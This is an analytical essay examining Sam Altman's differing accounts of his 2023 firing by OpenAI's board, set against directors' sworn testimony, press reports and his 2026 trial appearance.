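The essay may have been for show, and Altman may have told Tyrangiel what he really thought. He published the essay on the day the interview came out, so he hadn't simply calmed down in between. His swearing in the interview is easier to reconcile with the essay than the phrases "real deception" and "fake news," which accuse the directors of dishonesty. The essay's description of them as "well-meaning" is hard to square with his view that they misled him about his job and then fed false stories to reporters.

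But Altman was also generous to the old board in the interview, telling Tyrangiel that it had acted out of genuine, if misplaced, conviction. Quartz reported both his respect for the directors' beliefs and his fury at what they had done. He could believe that they were trying to do right by the world and also that they had deceived him during a weekend of negotiations and ruined his winter.

Much of the difference in tone probably comes from one account being written and the other spoken. Altman's written statements about the directors had been gracious since his first message to staff in November 2023, while his angrier remarks, to The Verge and at Davos, came in conversation. Tyrangiel described him as thinking carefully about audiences, so he would also have known that employees, investors and regulators would read his blog.

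So the essay and the interview are compatible, although the essay gives a very incomplete picture of what Altman thought. But if the directors could deceive him while meaning well, he could have done the same to them. His claim in the essay that everyone had good intentions therefore doesn't rebut the charge that he was "not consistently candid".

### Reception

Some readers took the essay much as Altman seems to have wanted. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, recommended it as a rare look at the thinking of a leader at the forefront of AI, and Fortune focused its article on his gratitude to Chesky and Conway. Outlets that started from the interview told the story differently. Quartz opened with the obscenity, while Futurism wrote that Altman had "unloaded" on the directors and argued that he now had more power over OpenAI than ever. Even so, Futurism thought he sounded more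 lucid when he admitted handling the attempt to remove directors badly.

Mowshowitz wrote one of the more detailed responses. He called the passage on the firing "about as good a statement as one could expect Altman to make", described Altman's remarks about the directors' convictions as excellent, and thanked him for acknowledging that he had tried to remove more than one director. His main objections were that OpenAI's governance had not become stronger, and that Altman had "a much better idea of what happened than he is letting on". He also thought the denial of sneakiness was clearly false.

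He was also unconvinced by the essay's account of departures. Altman wrote that teams "tend to turn over as they scale". Both Sutskever and Murati had left by then, and Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had lost almost all of its senior safety researchers, which growth alone didn't seem to explain.

Mowshowitz had long believed that Altman's conduct merited the firing, a conclusion he restated in a later post, *OpenAI #12*. His criticism is strongest where he can use Altman's own words. He objected to the phrase "real deception" because Altman's side had been issuing public ultimatums all weekend, and Altman had just told Tyrangiel that he demanded the resignation of the entire board. His claim that Altman "damn well knows" there was no deception is weaker, because he had no way of knowing what Altman believed. He also responded to the complaint about "fake news" by writing that Altman and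 his allies had planted false stories in major outlets during the crisis. Neither man identified any of the stories he meant, so readers couldn't check either accusation.

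## What Altman told The New Yorker and the jury in 2026

In 2026 two New Yorker reporters and an opposing lawyer questioned Altman at length about whether he had deceived his directors. Hardly any interviewer had asked him this outright in 2023 and 2024. The reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, interviewed him more than a dozen times for an investigation published in April, and he testified at the trial on 12 May. Between the article's publication and his testimony, he wrote a blog post in which he blamed himself more plainly than he had before.

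### "I can't change my personality"

The most disputed remark in the magazine article comes from a tense call after the firing, in which the board pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told Farrow and Marantz that he kept repeating "This is just so fucked up" and also said, "I can't change my personality."

Altman told the reporters that he didn't recall the exchange. He suggested he might have meant something like "I do try to be a unifying force", and said that being one had helped him make a great success of OpenAI. In his view, people criticised him because he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially in his early years in business. A board member interpreted the remark as Altman telling the directors "I have this trait where I lie to people" and that he wasn't going to stop.

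People say things like "I can't change my personality" in a crisis without meaning anything exact, and the witnesses are anonymous. If they were the directors who had just fired Altman, they also had a reason to remember the remark as a confession. But Altman's suggestion that he meant trying to unify people fits the conversation poorly. The directors had asked him about deception, and his explanation answers them only if unifying people had involved telling different people different things. His version and the board member's may therefore describe much the same habit and differ over whether it amounts to lying.

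The "conflict avoider" explanation has a similar weakness. Someone who hates confrontation may well tell colleagues what they want to hear, which is what Sutskever had worried about in his memos to the board. The explanation gives Altman a fairly innocent motive, but it doesn't make what he told them true. He tentatively traced his dislike of conflict to a violent attack he suffered as a teenager. The emphasis on his early years is odd, since he was 38 and had run OpenAI for more than four years when the board fired him.

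Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, pointed out that Altman doesn't recall the remark but doesn't deny it. Altman did deny other claims in the article, including that he had resisted leaving Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. He said he couldn't remember several other awkward conversations. One was a 2019 argument with Dario Amodei, who left the following year to co-found Anthropic, a rival AI company. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that a clause in the Microsoft contract existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and finally made a colleague confirm it was there. It is quite believable that Altman forgot a single sentence from the weekend of the firing, because he said his phone records show he was on the phone for more than twelve hours a day.

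He was more willing to talk about honesty in general. He told the reporters that some people want a leader who is "absolutely sure of what they think" and never changes, which he considered unrealistic in such a fast-moving field. When they asked whether running an AI company demanded unusual integrity, he replied that a lot of businesses could have a huge effect on society, but he later sent them a statement that began with "Yes".

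Altman spoke about the directors much as he had in the Bloomberg interview. He recalled that his first reaction to the idea of returning was that he would have to "pick up the pieces of their mess" while under suspicion, and that he wanted no part of it.

### The blog post of April 2026

Days after the article came out, an attacker firebombed Altman's home. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that he published a long post that Friday afternoon, before a shooting near his property that OpenAI said was unrelated. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quotes a passage in which he called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he was awake in the middle of the night and "pissed".

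The same post contains the admissions about the old board that Kotova reported. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes Altman as writing that being conflict-averse had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", so he no longer placed the fault mainly in his early years. He also wrote that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had "led to a huge mess for the company".

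In the Bloomberg interview, Altman blamed the mess entirely on the directors. In the post, he acknowledged helping to cause it, though his sentence could strictly mean that the conflict led to the mess, rather than his handling of it. Either way, he was a party to the conflict. He still didn't say what he had done badly, and someone can handle a conflict badly without misleading anyone, so the post neither confirms nor rebuts the charge about his candour.

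Altman wrote in the post that he had been thinking about the coming trial and was proud of having refused Musk sole control of OpenAI. He testified a month later.

### Under his own lawyer's questions

The week before Altman testified, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). This was a difficulty for Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was well known to the people called for jury service, but that fewer of them knew who Altman was. The jurors had also already heard from Toner and McCauley, and the day before Altman testified, Sutskever told them he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

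Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, questioned Altman first. Lopatto and Field (2026), posting from the trial for The Verge, give the fullest running account of this part. Altman said the firing completely shocked him. He said he had told the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it", and they had answered that it was too late to stop. "I was in this like fog of war," he said of the hours that followed. When he began talking to directors about coming back, he was still very angry and thought he would have to "clean up a mess I didn't make".

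Altman used his strongest language to describe how the firing felt. He said he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it "about to be destroyed", and that he was angry, hurt and upset. "It felt like an incredible betrayal," he said. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gives the longest account of his response to the accusation itself. "I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman told the jury. He said he had only been trying to make safe AI and get it to humanity, that he felt "badly for the misunderstandings", and that "that was never my intent".

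Altman's denial under oath that he meant to deceive the directors answers the charge directly, which neither "Reflections" nor the Fridman interview does. But its wording does not deny that the directors ended up with false or missing information, which can happen through haste or optimism. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, gave The New Yorker a description that would fit this explanation. She said Altman was no "Machiavellian villain" but was so "caught up in his own self-belief" that he could convince himself of his own shifting sales pitches. The four directors held a harsher view, though a denial of intent is hard to disprove.

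### Under cross-examination

Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, opened by asking Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy". Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes." *I've seen Sam Altman in action plenty of times* (Council, 2026), a Business Insider reporter's first-hand account, includes the exchange. Altman had also hedged before saying yes when Farrow and Marantz asked him about integrity.

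Molo then asked Altman whether the jury should believe his testimony, and Altman said it should. Molo also asked whether he always told the truth. According to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), Altman said that he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie. Most people would have to say the same if they were honest, and a flat "yes" would have invited Molo to produce a counterexample. Most reporters quoted a more polished line, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

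Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley had described a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. Molo also brought up Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. When he asked whether people had repeatedly called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

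Altman mostly said that he hadn't heard the particular witnesses' testimony or didn't know what they had said, though he disagreed with it. The exception was his remark that there had been "a breakdown in trust between me and the board" and a big difference of opinion. When Molo asked if it mattered to him to find out what was going on in the trial, Altman said it did, but that he also had "a very busy day job" and couldn't be there every day.

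His answer was weak. Altman was a defendant, the witnesses were accusing him of lying, and he could have lost that day job because of the trial. He didn't have to attend every session, but he could have learned what Toner and McCauley had said from news coverage. By saying that he didn't know, he avoided contradicting them point by point, much as he had avoided a "line-by-line refutation" of Toner in Geneva two years earlier.

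When Molo asked about the firing, Altman would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed it to miscommunication and the breakdown in trust, and said he doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason, according to The Mendocino Voice's report on his testimony (2026). OpenAI had used the phrase "breakdown in trust" in March 2024 in its published summary of the outside review. Like "misunderstandings", the phrase describes a failure between two parties without identifying who caused it.

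According to *Memes on his phone! Sam Altman's trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), Molo also tried to use the New Yorker article, but the judge sustained an objection from OpenAI's side, and the jurors learned only that the article existed. By then Molo had spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, and Lopatto thought everybody had got the point. The judge reminded the jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence". This also matters for readers of the coverage, because much of what sounds most damaging in it came from Molo and not from a witness.

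### What changed after "Reflections"

The quotations from 12 May come from reporters in the courtroom, and they don't always match. Council reported "I believe so" where The Mendocino Voice reported "I think so". Asked whether he would ever fire himself as chief executive, Altman said he had "no current plans" or "no present intent" to do so, depending on the report. These small differences don't affect the sense, but they do mean that a phrase missing from the coverage may still have been spoken during the several hours of testimony.

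With that caution, the phrase "fog of war" clearly carried over from "Reflections", though in the essay it described everyone's confusion ("none of us" could get answers) and in court it described Altman's own. He had used the word "misunderstandings" about himself and the directors in November 2023, then in "Reflections" only in a general remark about fast-growing companies. On the stand it became his main explanation again.

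Altman's claim that he had to clean up a mess comes from the Bloomberg interview, not the essay, and he repeated it to The New Yorker and then to the jury. He told the jury it was "a mess I didn't make", which seems to conflict with his blog post of a month before, where he said his own bad handling of a conflict had led to a mess. Lopatto's notes suggest that he was telling the jury what he had thought at the time, which would make the two statements compatible. Even so, a juror who hadn't read the blog post would have been left with the account more favorable to Altman.

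Altman seems not to have called the directors' actions a "betrayal" before, but he probably already felt betrayed. He had told Tyrangiel that they practised "real deception" on him during the negotiations. McCauley testified that in the days after the firing the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". McCauley's account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Altman having felt betrayed from the first day and been slow to say so in public.

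In "Reflections", Altman called the firing a failure of governance by well-meaning people, "myself included". None of the detailed accounts of his testimony shows him repeating this, calling the directors well-meaning, or saying, as he did in April, that he had behaved badly. The closest statement is that he felt badly about the misunderstandings, which expresses regret without admitting fault.

Molo introduced the phrase about governance to the jury by playing the clip from the Fridman interview in which Altman conceded that the board's power to fire him had failed in practice. Savitt then gave Altman a chance to limit the damage, and Altman clarified that, technically, the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

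The clip explains much of the change of tone. The concession had made Altman sound thoughtful on a podcast, but in Oakland it was evidence for Musk, whose lawyers were arguing that the nonprofit didn't really control the business or Altman. Any admission that he had mishandled his directors would have helped them in the same way, and Musk was asking the court to remove him from his post. Altman also couldn't choose what he was asked about. Savitt had no reason to ask what he had done wrong, and Molo wanted to hear about lies rather than shared mistakes. The missing admissions are therefore poor evidence that Altman had changed his mind since April. The word "betrayal" did suit the trial, because Musk claimed that he was the one who had been betrayed.

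### How he came across

The reporters in the room disagreed about how well Altman did. Council, who had covered him since ChatGPT's release, found the first hour breezy and familiar, but was then shocked by how little Altman did to protect his reputation. He wrote that the "confident, loquacious CEO" was gone, and that Altman could perhaps have made the trial his full-time job for a week. Luciano-Adams thought Altman appeared to waver when confronted with the examples. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* called the cross-examination "a much needed win for Musk", who had struggled until then to make a convincing case.

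Lopatto found Altman soft-spoken and thought he seemed confused and hurt, but she was more critical of the lawyer, Molo, whose work she found unimpressive. She was struck that Altman "rather mildly answered every insulting question", whereas Musk had been ready to fight over everything. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) draws a similar contrast with Musk, who spent three days on the stand and at times lost his temper.

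Savitt told reporters afterwards that Molo had been "barking at you like a dog" and that Altman had no real opportunity to defend himself. Savitt was paid to argue for Altman's side, and his complaint is only partly fair, because he questioned Altman again after Molo had finished.

These observers watched the same few hours, and mildness under attack can look like honesty or evasion. Their impressions are better evidence of how Altman performs under pressure than of what he told his directors in 2023. The jurors decided the case on the time limit for filing it, so their impression of him remains unknown.

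### Since the verdict

Altman spoke about the firing again on 16 November 2026, the day before its third anniversary, at an event held by the news outlet Semafor. The interviewer, Reed Albergotti, asked whether Jensen Huang should return to Nvidia, the chipmaker he had led, and remarked that a letter supporting Huang looked copied from the one Altman's supporters had drafted in 2023. Altman said he didn't know enough to answer. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Heroes have flaws’*, he said he felt strong personal empathy for Huang and still remembered what his own removal had been like. In the reported exchange, he did not discuss why his own board had acted.

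## What the board told him and why it acted

In "Reflections", Altman writes that the directors fired him in public "with no warning" and that nobody could get "satisfactory answers" about what had happened or why. The directors admit the first claim. The second is only partly right, because they published a reason as soon as the call ended but withheld the details for months.

### No warning

Altman has said little about what the directors told him on the call. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he recalled that he "really couldn't get much in the way of answers" that Friday. In court he said he warned them that a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. He doesn't say in either account that he asked for an example of his dishonesty, or that the directors refused to give one. He may well have asked, but the announcement was about to go out, so the directors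 were informing him of a decision that nothing he said could have changed.

Toner agrees that the four directors kept Altman uninformed, and says they did so deliberately. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said they believed that if Altman had "any inkling" of their decision, he would do "everything in his power to undermine the board" before it could vote. They therefore told "essentially almost no one in advance" apart from their lawyers.

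Sutskever gave much the same reason in an October 2025 deposition. He had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

The outside review also supports Altman here. According to OpenAI's published summary of the review, which *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* reproduces, the directors acted without telling key stakeholders beforehand, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. This is the best part of his case, because the directors were about to say publicly that he was not candid with them and hadn't put their evidence to him.

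Although the firing surprised Altman, he had some warning that the directors were unhappy. Toner told The TED AI Show that they had been trying to set up better structures and processes to deal with their problems with him. She also complained that he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, so somebody must have raised those incidents with him. In his memo, Sutskever accuses Altman of retaliating against Murati for her feedback, so by that account she had criticised him directly. In the extracts that Mowshowitz published from the Bloomberg interview, Altman acknowledges that he had had "issues with various board members".

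### A reason without details

The board gave a public reason for firing Altman that afternoon, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid". According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale examined the announcement and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That finding counts against the idea that the phrase concealed another reason. It also casts some doubt on Altman's remark about "satisfactory answers", which he wrote ten months after OpenAI published the summary.

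Altman could fairly reply that a conclusion without a single example is not an explanation.

Altman's best witness on this point is Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who testified the day before him. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella didn't know about the firing in advance and was "pretty surprised, to say the least". He thought a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He spoke to directors afterwards but couldn't get clear answers about their decision. In CNBC's fuller account, which appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, Nadella said the language about candour "just didn't sort of suffice". He wanted to know what incidents lay behind it, but the directors didn't describe any.

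Nadella was hardly neutral, because Microsoft had billions at stake and he wanted the business to continue without interruption. He and McCauley also gave different accounts of what he had asked of the directors when they spoke. She testified that, as best she could recall, he wanted to put things back as they had been, whereas he denied ever demanding Altman's return. But his account of whether the directors explained themselves fits with everything else known about that weekend.

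Murati knew a good deal about why the directors distrusted Altman. Sutskever testified in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her, and that he had probably shown her the finished document, though he had no definite memory of doing so. So when Altman wrote that "none of us" could get answers, he was including at least one person who had supplied some of them. Murati herself told The Verge "We don't know," but she was answering with Altman on the line, on the day he formally resumed as her boss, and she may not have known which complaint finally decided the matter.

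In a call within days of the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. His complaint that he lacked details is therefore accurate about the Friday he was fired and much of the weekend, but not about the months that followed.

### Why the directors kept quiet

The directors told nobody before the firing because they feared Altman would interfere, but that can't explain why they still gave no details afterwards, when he already knew and was organising his return.

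The board's silence was partly for legal reasons. A company that publicly accuses a named executive of particular lies risks a lawsuit, and lawyers usually advise it to say as little as possible. Mowshowitz, in his response to "Reflections", attributed the silence to legal and other fears and a wish not to destroy OpenAI. Bilawal Sidhu, the host of The TED AI Show, said that after Altman's return Toner was also advised to keep quiet while the investigation was under way.

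Toner gave one interview before then, to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023, but she wouldn't discuss the incidents. Fortune (2023) reported that she told the Journal an OpenAI lawyer had warned her during the crisis that the firing might cause the company to collapse, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic. A director who had just heard that would have been very careful about publicly accusing the chief executive.

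The directors also had sources to protect. Their evidence came largely from Murati and Sutskever, and anyone at OpenAI who saw the screenshots could have worked out who had taken them. Toner said employees feared Altman and had seen him retaliate against critics. She offered this to explain why so few spoke against his return, but it would also have discouraged the directors from publishing what their sources had told them. Murati's position made disclosure harder still, because the board had just made her interim chief executive and she had to lead a staff who mostly wanted Altman back.

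All this makes the short public statement understandable, but it doesn't excuse the failure to tell Nadella more. The directors could have described two or three incidents to him in confidence, without naming anybody. They had spent weeks talking to each other and their lawyers, and could have prepared for their largest investor's most predictable question. In a later post, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Mowshowitz argues that the firing would have succeeded if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start. He blames the directors as well as Murati and Sutskever, who wouldn't explain their complaints to the staff. Nobody can know whether he is right, but the silence let other people supply a motive for the firing.

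### Altman's changing account of their motive

Altman has given more than one explanation for the firing. He told Fridman that well-meaning people had made the decision under "time pressure". In the Bloomberg interview, he attributed the directors' "misplaced but genuine conviction" to a sincere worry about AGI (artificial general intelligence) going wrong. He added that perhaps they had also thought AGI "was right around the corner and we weren't being responsible with it".

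Altman was more suspicious on the witness stand. He doubted that candour was "the full reason" for his firing and, according to Daily Journal, added in support, "they asked me to come back the next morning."

The Bloomberg version sounds the most generous and is also very convenient for Altman. If the directors fired him because they were frightened of AI, they disagreed with him about technology, as honest people can, and he can respect their convictions while thinking they were wrong. He has much less to be generous about if they fired him because they couldn't believe what he told them.

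It also conflicts with evidence he had when he said it. OpenAI's summary of the outside review says the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from the pace of development, and attributes it to a loss of trust. When Toner gave her account in May 2024, Bret Taylor, the chairman of the new board, quoted the finding about safety in reply, PYMNTS reported. He evidently meant to rebut her, which was odd, because she had been saying much the same thing since the month after the firing. She had told the Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. She had also written on X that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work.

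Altman gave Bloomberg a motive that one of the four directors had denied and OpenAI's own review had rejected. He hedged the part about AGI being close with a "maybe", and he was describing the state of mind of other people, who might not have told the lawyers everything. But the only evidence he gave was one remark Toner made after the firing.

### What the directors said under oath

Three of the four directors have explained their votes in sworn testimony. In a recording played for the jury, Toner said that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior". According to Newsday (2026), she said the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a longer version of her answer, which also includes his "manipulation of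 board processes" and complaints from two members of his inner management team about how he managed people.

McCauley divided the directors' worries into "buckets of concerns". According to The Mendocino Voice's report of her recorded testimony, these were resistance to oversight, lies, and the unhappiness of senior managers. She blamed Altman's behaviour for "repeated crisis events". "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that she described the atmosphere at OpenAI as a "toxic culture of lying", which is harsher than the wording in other reports.

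Their accounts match each other and the board's original statement, and Toner's has stayed the same since December 2023, which gives them some credibility. But both women wanted to justify a decision after which they lost their seats, and they had discussed it together for weeks beforehand. The setting also mattered, because Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear that Altman was a liar and had much less reason to ask whether the directors had also been afraid of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that Musk's team spent a significant amount of time on the firing.

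Sutskever is a better witness on motive because he had reasons to play the matter down. He had apologised for his part in the firing and signed the letter calling for the board to resign. When he gave his deposition, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Yet he confirmed that when he wrote the memo, he believed its first-page claim that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He had thought the appropriate action was "termination".

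Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He wouldn't call it planning, because it hadn't been feasible until several directors left. He said he was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". This makes the popular theory that some discovery in the autumn of 2023 frightened him into acting very unlikely. It also means that he had settled on removing Altman long before he assembled the evidence, and that he chose his moment by counting votes. He could have done so out of ambition or out of a sincere belief that Altman was dishonest. He told the jury that he felt "a great deal of ownership" over OpenAI and didn't want it to be destroyed.

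Most of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, did not check her stories with the other people involved, and said in his deposition that he had "fully believed" her. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. The reliance on second-hand reports weakens the memo as evidence of what Altman did. It matters much less for judging the directors' motives, since a director's distrust can be just as sincere when the report behind it is false.

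Less is known about D'Angelo than about the other directors. Toner says all four had stopped believing Altman, but she was speaking for D'Angelo, who stayed on the board that took Altman back. Sutskever's deposition gives her claim some indirect support. He recalled that one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots, which led him to write the memo. If it was D'Angelo, he was looking for evidence about Altman's conduct in the weeks before the vote.

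### The "effective altruist" plot

Within days, Altman's supporters were blaming the firing on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Toner had ties to it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the world's progress towards the benefits of AI. According to this theory, a small group of believers had tried to stop a company they thought was dangerous, and their complaint about Altman's candour was a pretext.

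The theory is stronger than its critics usually allow. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. According to Sutskever, on the weekend of the firing the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other, but he remembered the other directors being much more favourable to the proposal than he was, Toner most of all. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, also brought up personal connections. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, and Holden Karnofsky, who was associated with the same funder, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

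Toner denies Sutskever's version of the merger talks. Mowshowitz, who finds her highly credible, reports that she said the directors considered the idea only very briefly and that it was unrelated to the rest of what happened. Sutskever himself said the talks were extremely short and ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised. A board that has just fired its chief executive and fears losing its staff might consider a merger even if that was not why it fired him.

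Sutskever's role is the main problem with the plot theory. The firing needed all four votes, and he was the director who had wanted it longest. Yet he said he was "very unhappy" about the idea of joining Anthropic. He thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point he had supported removing her. He hadn't had much contact with her or McCauley that year before the discussions about Altman. Toner and McCauley may have given more weight to the dangers of AI than they have admitted, but they couldn't have removed Altman without Sutskever, whose complaints were largely about how Altman ran the company.

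Daniel Eth, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the deposition that Sutskever and Murati had led the effort, and that effective altruism had played a minor role but "somehow" ended up as the scapegoat. Mowshowitz agrees, and also treats the scapegoating as a deliberate and brilliant move by Altman's side. But he is sympathetic to the people who were blamed, and he doesn't show that anybody planned it. Khosla and others may simply have believed that effective altruism was to blame, especially since the directors weren't offering a better explanation.

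### Toner's remark about destroying the company

Supporters of the plot theory most often cite a remark Toner made to OpenAI's executives after the firing. According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't come back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had said so even more directly.

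Altman told Tyrangiel that people made fun of Toner for the remark, but "that's what courage of convictions actually looks like." He used the remark to support his view that the directors had acted from conviction about AI.

The remark was defensible as a statement about OpenAI's structure, because the directors' duty to the mission could have required them to let the company fail if it ever became a danger to humanity. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, though his answer at the time was "definitely" no. She was also responding to something close to a threat. A board that accepted the executives' argument could never remove a chief executive whose staff were loyal enough to leave with him.

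But the remark is poor evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman. She made it after the firing, when the company's collapse had become a real possibility. She told the Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI, and the outside review found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise it. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors misjudged the staff badly, but if they had been willing to destroy the company for the sake of safety, they would at least have foreseen the danger.

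### Nadella's guess about jealousy

Nadella gave the jury another explanation. The American Bazaar (2026) quotes him as saying he felt "there must have been some jealousies or communications or what have you". He was guessing, because he had tried to find out the reason and the directors had told him nothing more specific.

The guess was reasonable, at least about Sutskever. In one part of the memo, Sutskever accuses Altman of undermining him and setting Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, against him. When Eddy asked what the lies were, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Someone in that position would naturally be hurt as well as suspicious, and might not have known which feeling was stronger.

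Jealousy does much less to explain the actions of Toner and McCauley, who had no jobs at OpenAI to protect and no colleague to envy. A personal grievance also wouldn't make Sutskever's complaint false. If Altman was telling colleagues contradictory things, the people he misled would be the most resentful witnesses, but they would also know the most about what he had said.

### Fear of AI and distrust of Altman

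For this board, fear of what OpenAI was building was hard to separate from distrust of Altman, although Altman's account to Bloomberg and Toner's early denials both imply that the directors acted from one motive or the other.

The three outside directors had to decide whether OpenAI was developing a potentially dangerous technology responsibly, and they learned most of what they knew about the company from Altman. Toner described the chief executive as a board's "main conduit to the company". McCauley said she joined the board cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure, but thought it could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. By 2023 she increasingly doubted that the directors were really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

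The more seriously McCauley and Toner took the risks of AI, the less dishonesty they could accept from Altman. Directors who think a company's products are harmless can tolerate a chief executive who exaggerates if the business does well, but if they think the next product might be dangerous, they have to know whether he is telling the truth about the tests.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how nonprofits are run, made a version of this argument to the jury. He said that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, and that a board should not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he answered on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. But the principle doesn't depend on the disputed facts, and it is hard to see how a board could supervise safety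 without such information.

Toner's statement that the firing wasn't about AI safety was slightly oversimplified. One of her own complaints was that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She also said that the two executives who came to the board didn't think he was "the right person to lead the company to AGI", which is a judgement about both his character and the technology.

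None of this makes Altman's version right. He said the directors were worried that AGI was near and that OpenAI was being irresponsible with it. If that had been their main reason, they would presumably have objected just as strongly to a completely honest chief executive moving at the same speed. Toner says they didn't want to slow the company down, and the outside review also found that the pace of development wasn't the cause. Fear of AI probably raised the standard of honesty that the directors expected from Altman, but their complaint was about his honesty.

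### The invitation to come back

At the trial, Altman argued that if the directors had really fired him for being dishonest, they would not have wanted him back the following morning.

Altman's description of the invitation to return has become stronger over time. He told Fridman that two of the directors called on the Saturday morning, said they hadn't meant to destabilise things, and asked, "Can we talk about you coming back?" In the Bloomberg interview, he again said that two directors "wanted to talk" about it. By May 2026 he was saying "they asked me to come back". In the earlier accounts, only two of the four directors who fired him called, and they asked to discuss his return, which is less than an offer. McCauley testified that the directors didn't think restoring the old arrangement was the right move, which suggests that the board was far from united behind his return. The directors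 appointed Shear on the Sunday night.

Altman told Fridman that the two directors also said they were calling because they were worried about the damage to OpenAI. They could have distrusted him as much as they had that Friday and still decided that losing the company would be worse.

The invitation to return suggests that at least two of the directors didn't consider Altman too dishonest to ever work with again, and that they hadn't thought hard enough about what would happen once he was gone. But it doesn't support the idea that they had a hidden reason for firing him. If their secret reason had been a fear that he would be reckless with a dangerous technology, asking him back the next day would have been even stranger. The same argument applies equally to the motive he had given to Bloomberg.

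Taken literally, though, his doubt that candour was "the full reason" matches the directors' own accounts. Toner said there was no single cause. The board's public statement mentioned only his lack of candour, but she and McCauley also listed his resistance to oversight and his treatment of senior managers. Those complaints are also about his conduct, so they don't help his case much.

### Time pressure

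Altman's remark to Fridman about time pressure suggests that the directors decided in a hurry, but Toner describes a much slower process. She says the two executives came forward mostly in October, and by late that month the directors were talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman. They discussed it "very intensively" for several weeks. By then Sutskever had been thinking about it for a year, and Toner had had doubts for even longer.

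But when Eddy asked Sutskever to assess the process, he said it "was rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. OpenAI's summary of the outside review also refers to an "abridged timeframe". The summary had only just come out when Altman spoke to Fridman, so he may have had that in mind.

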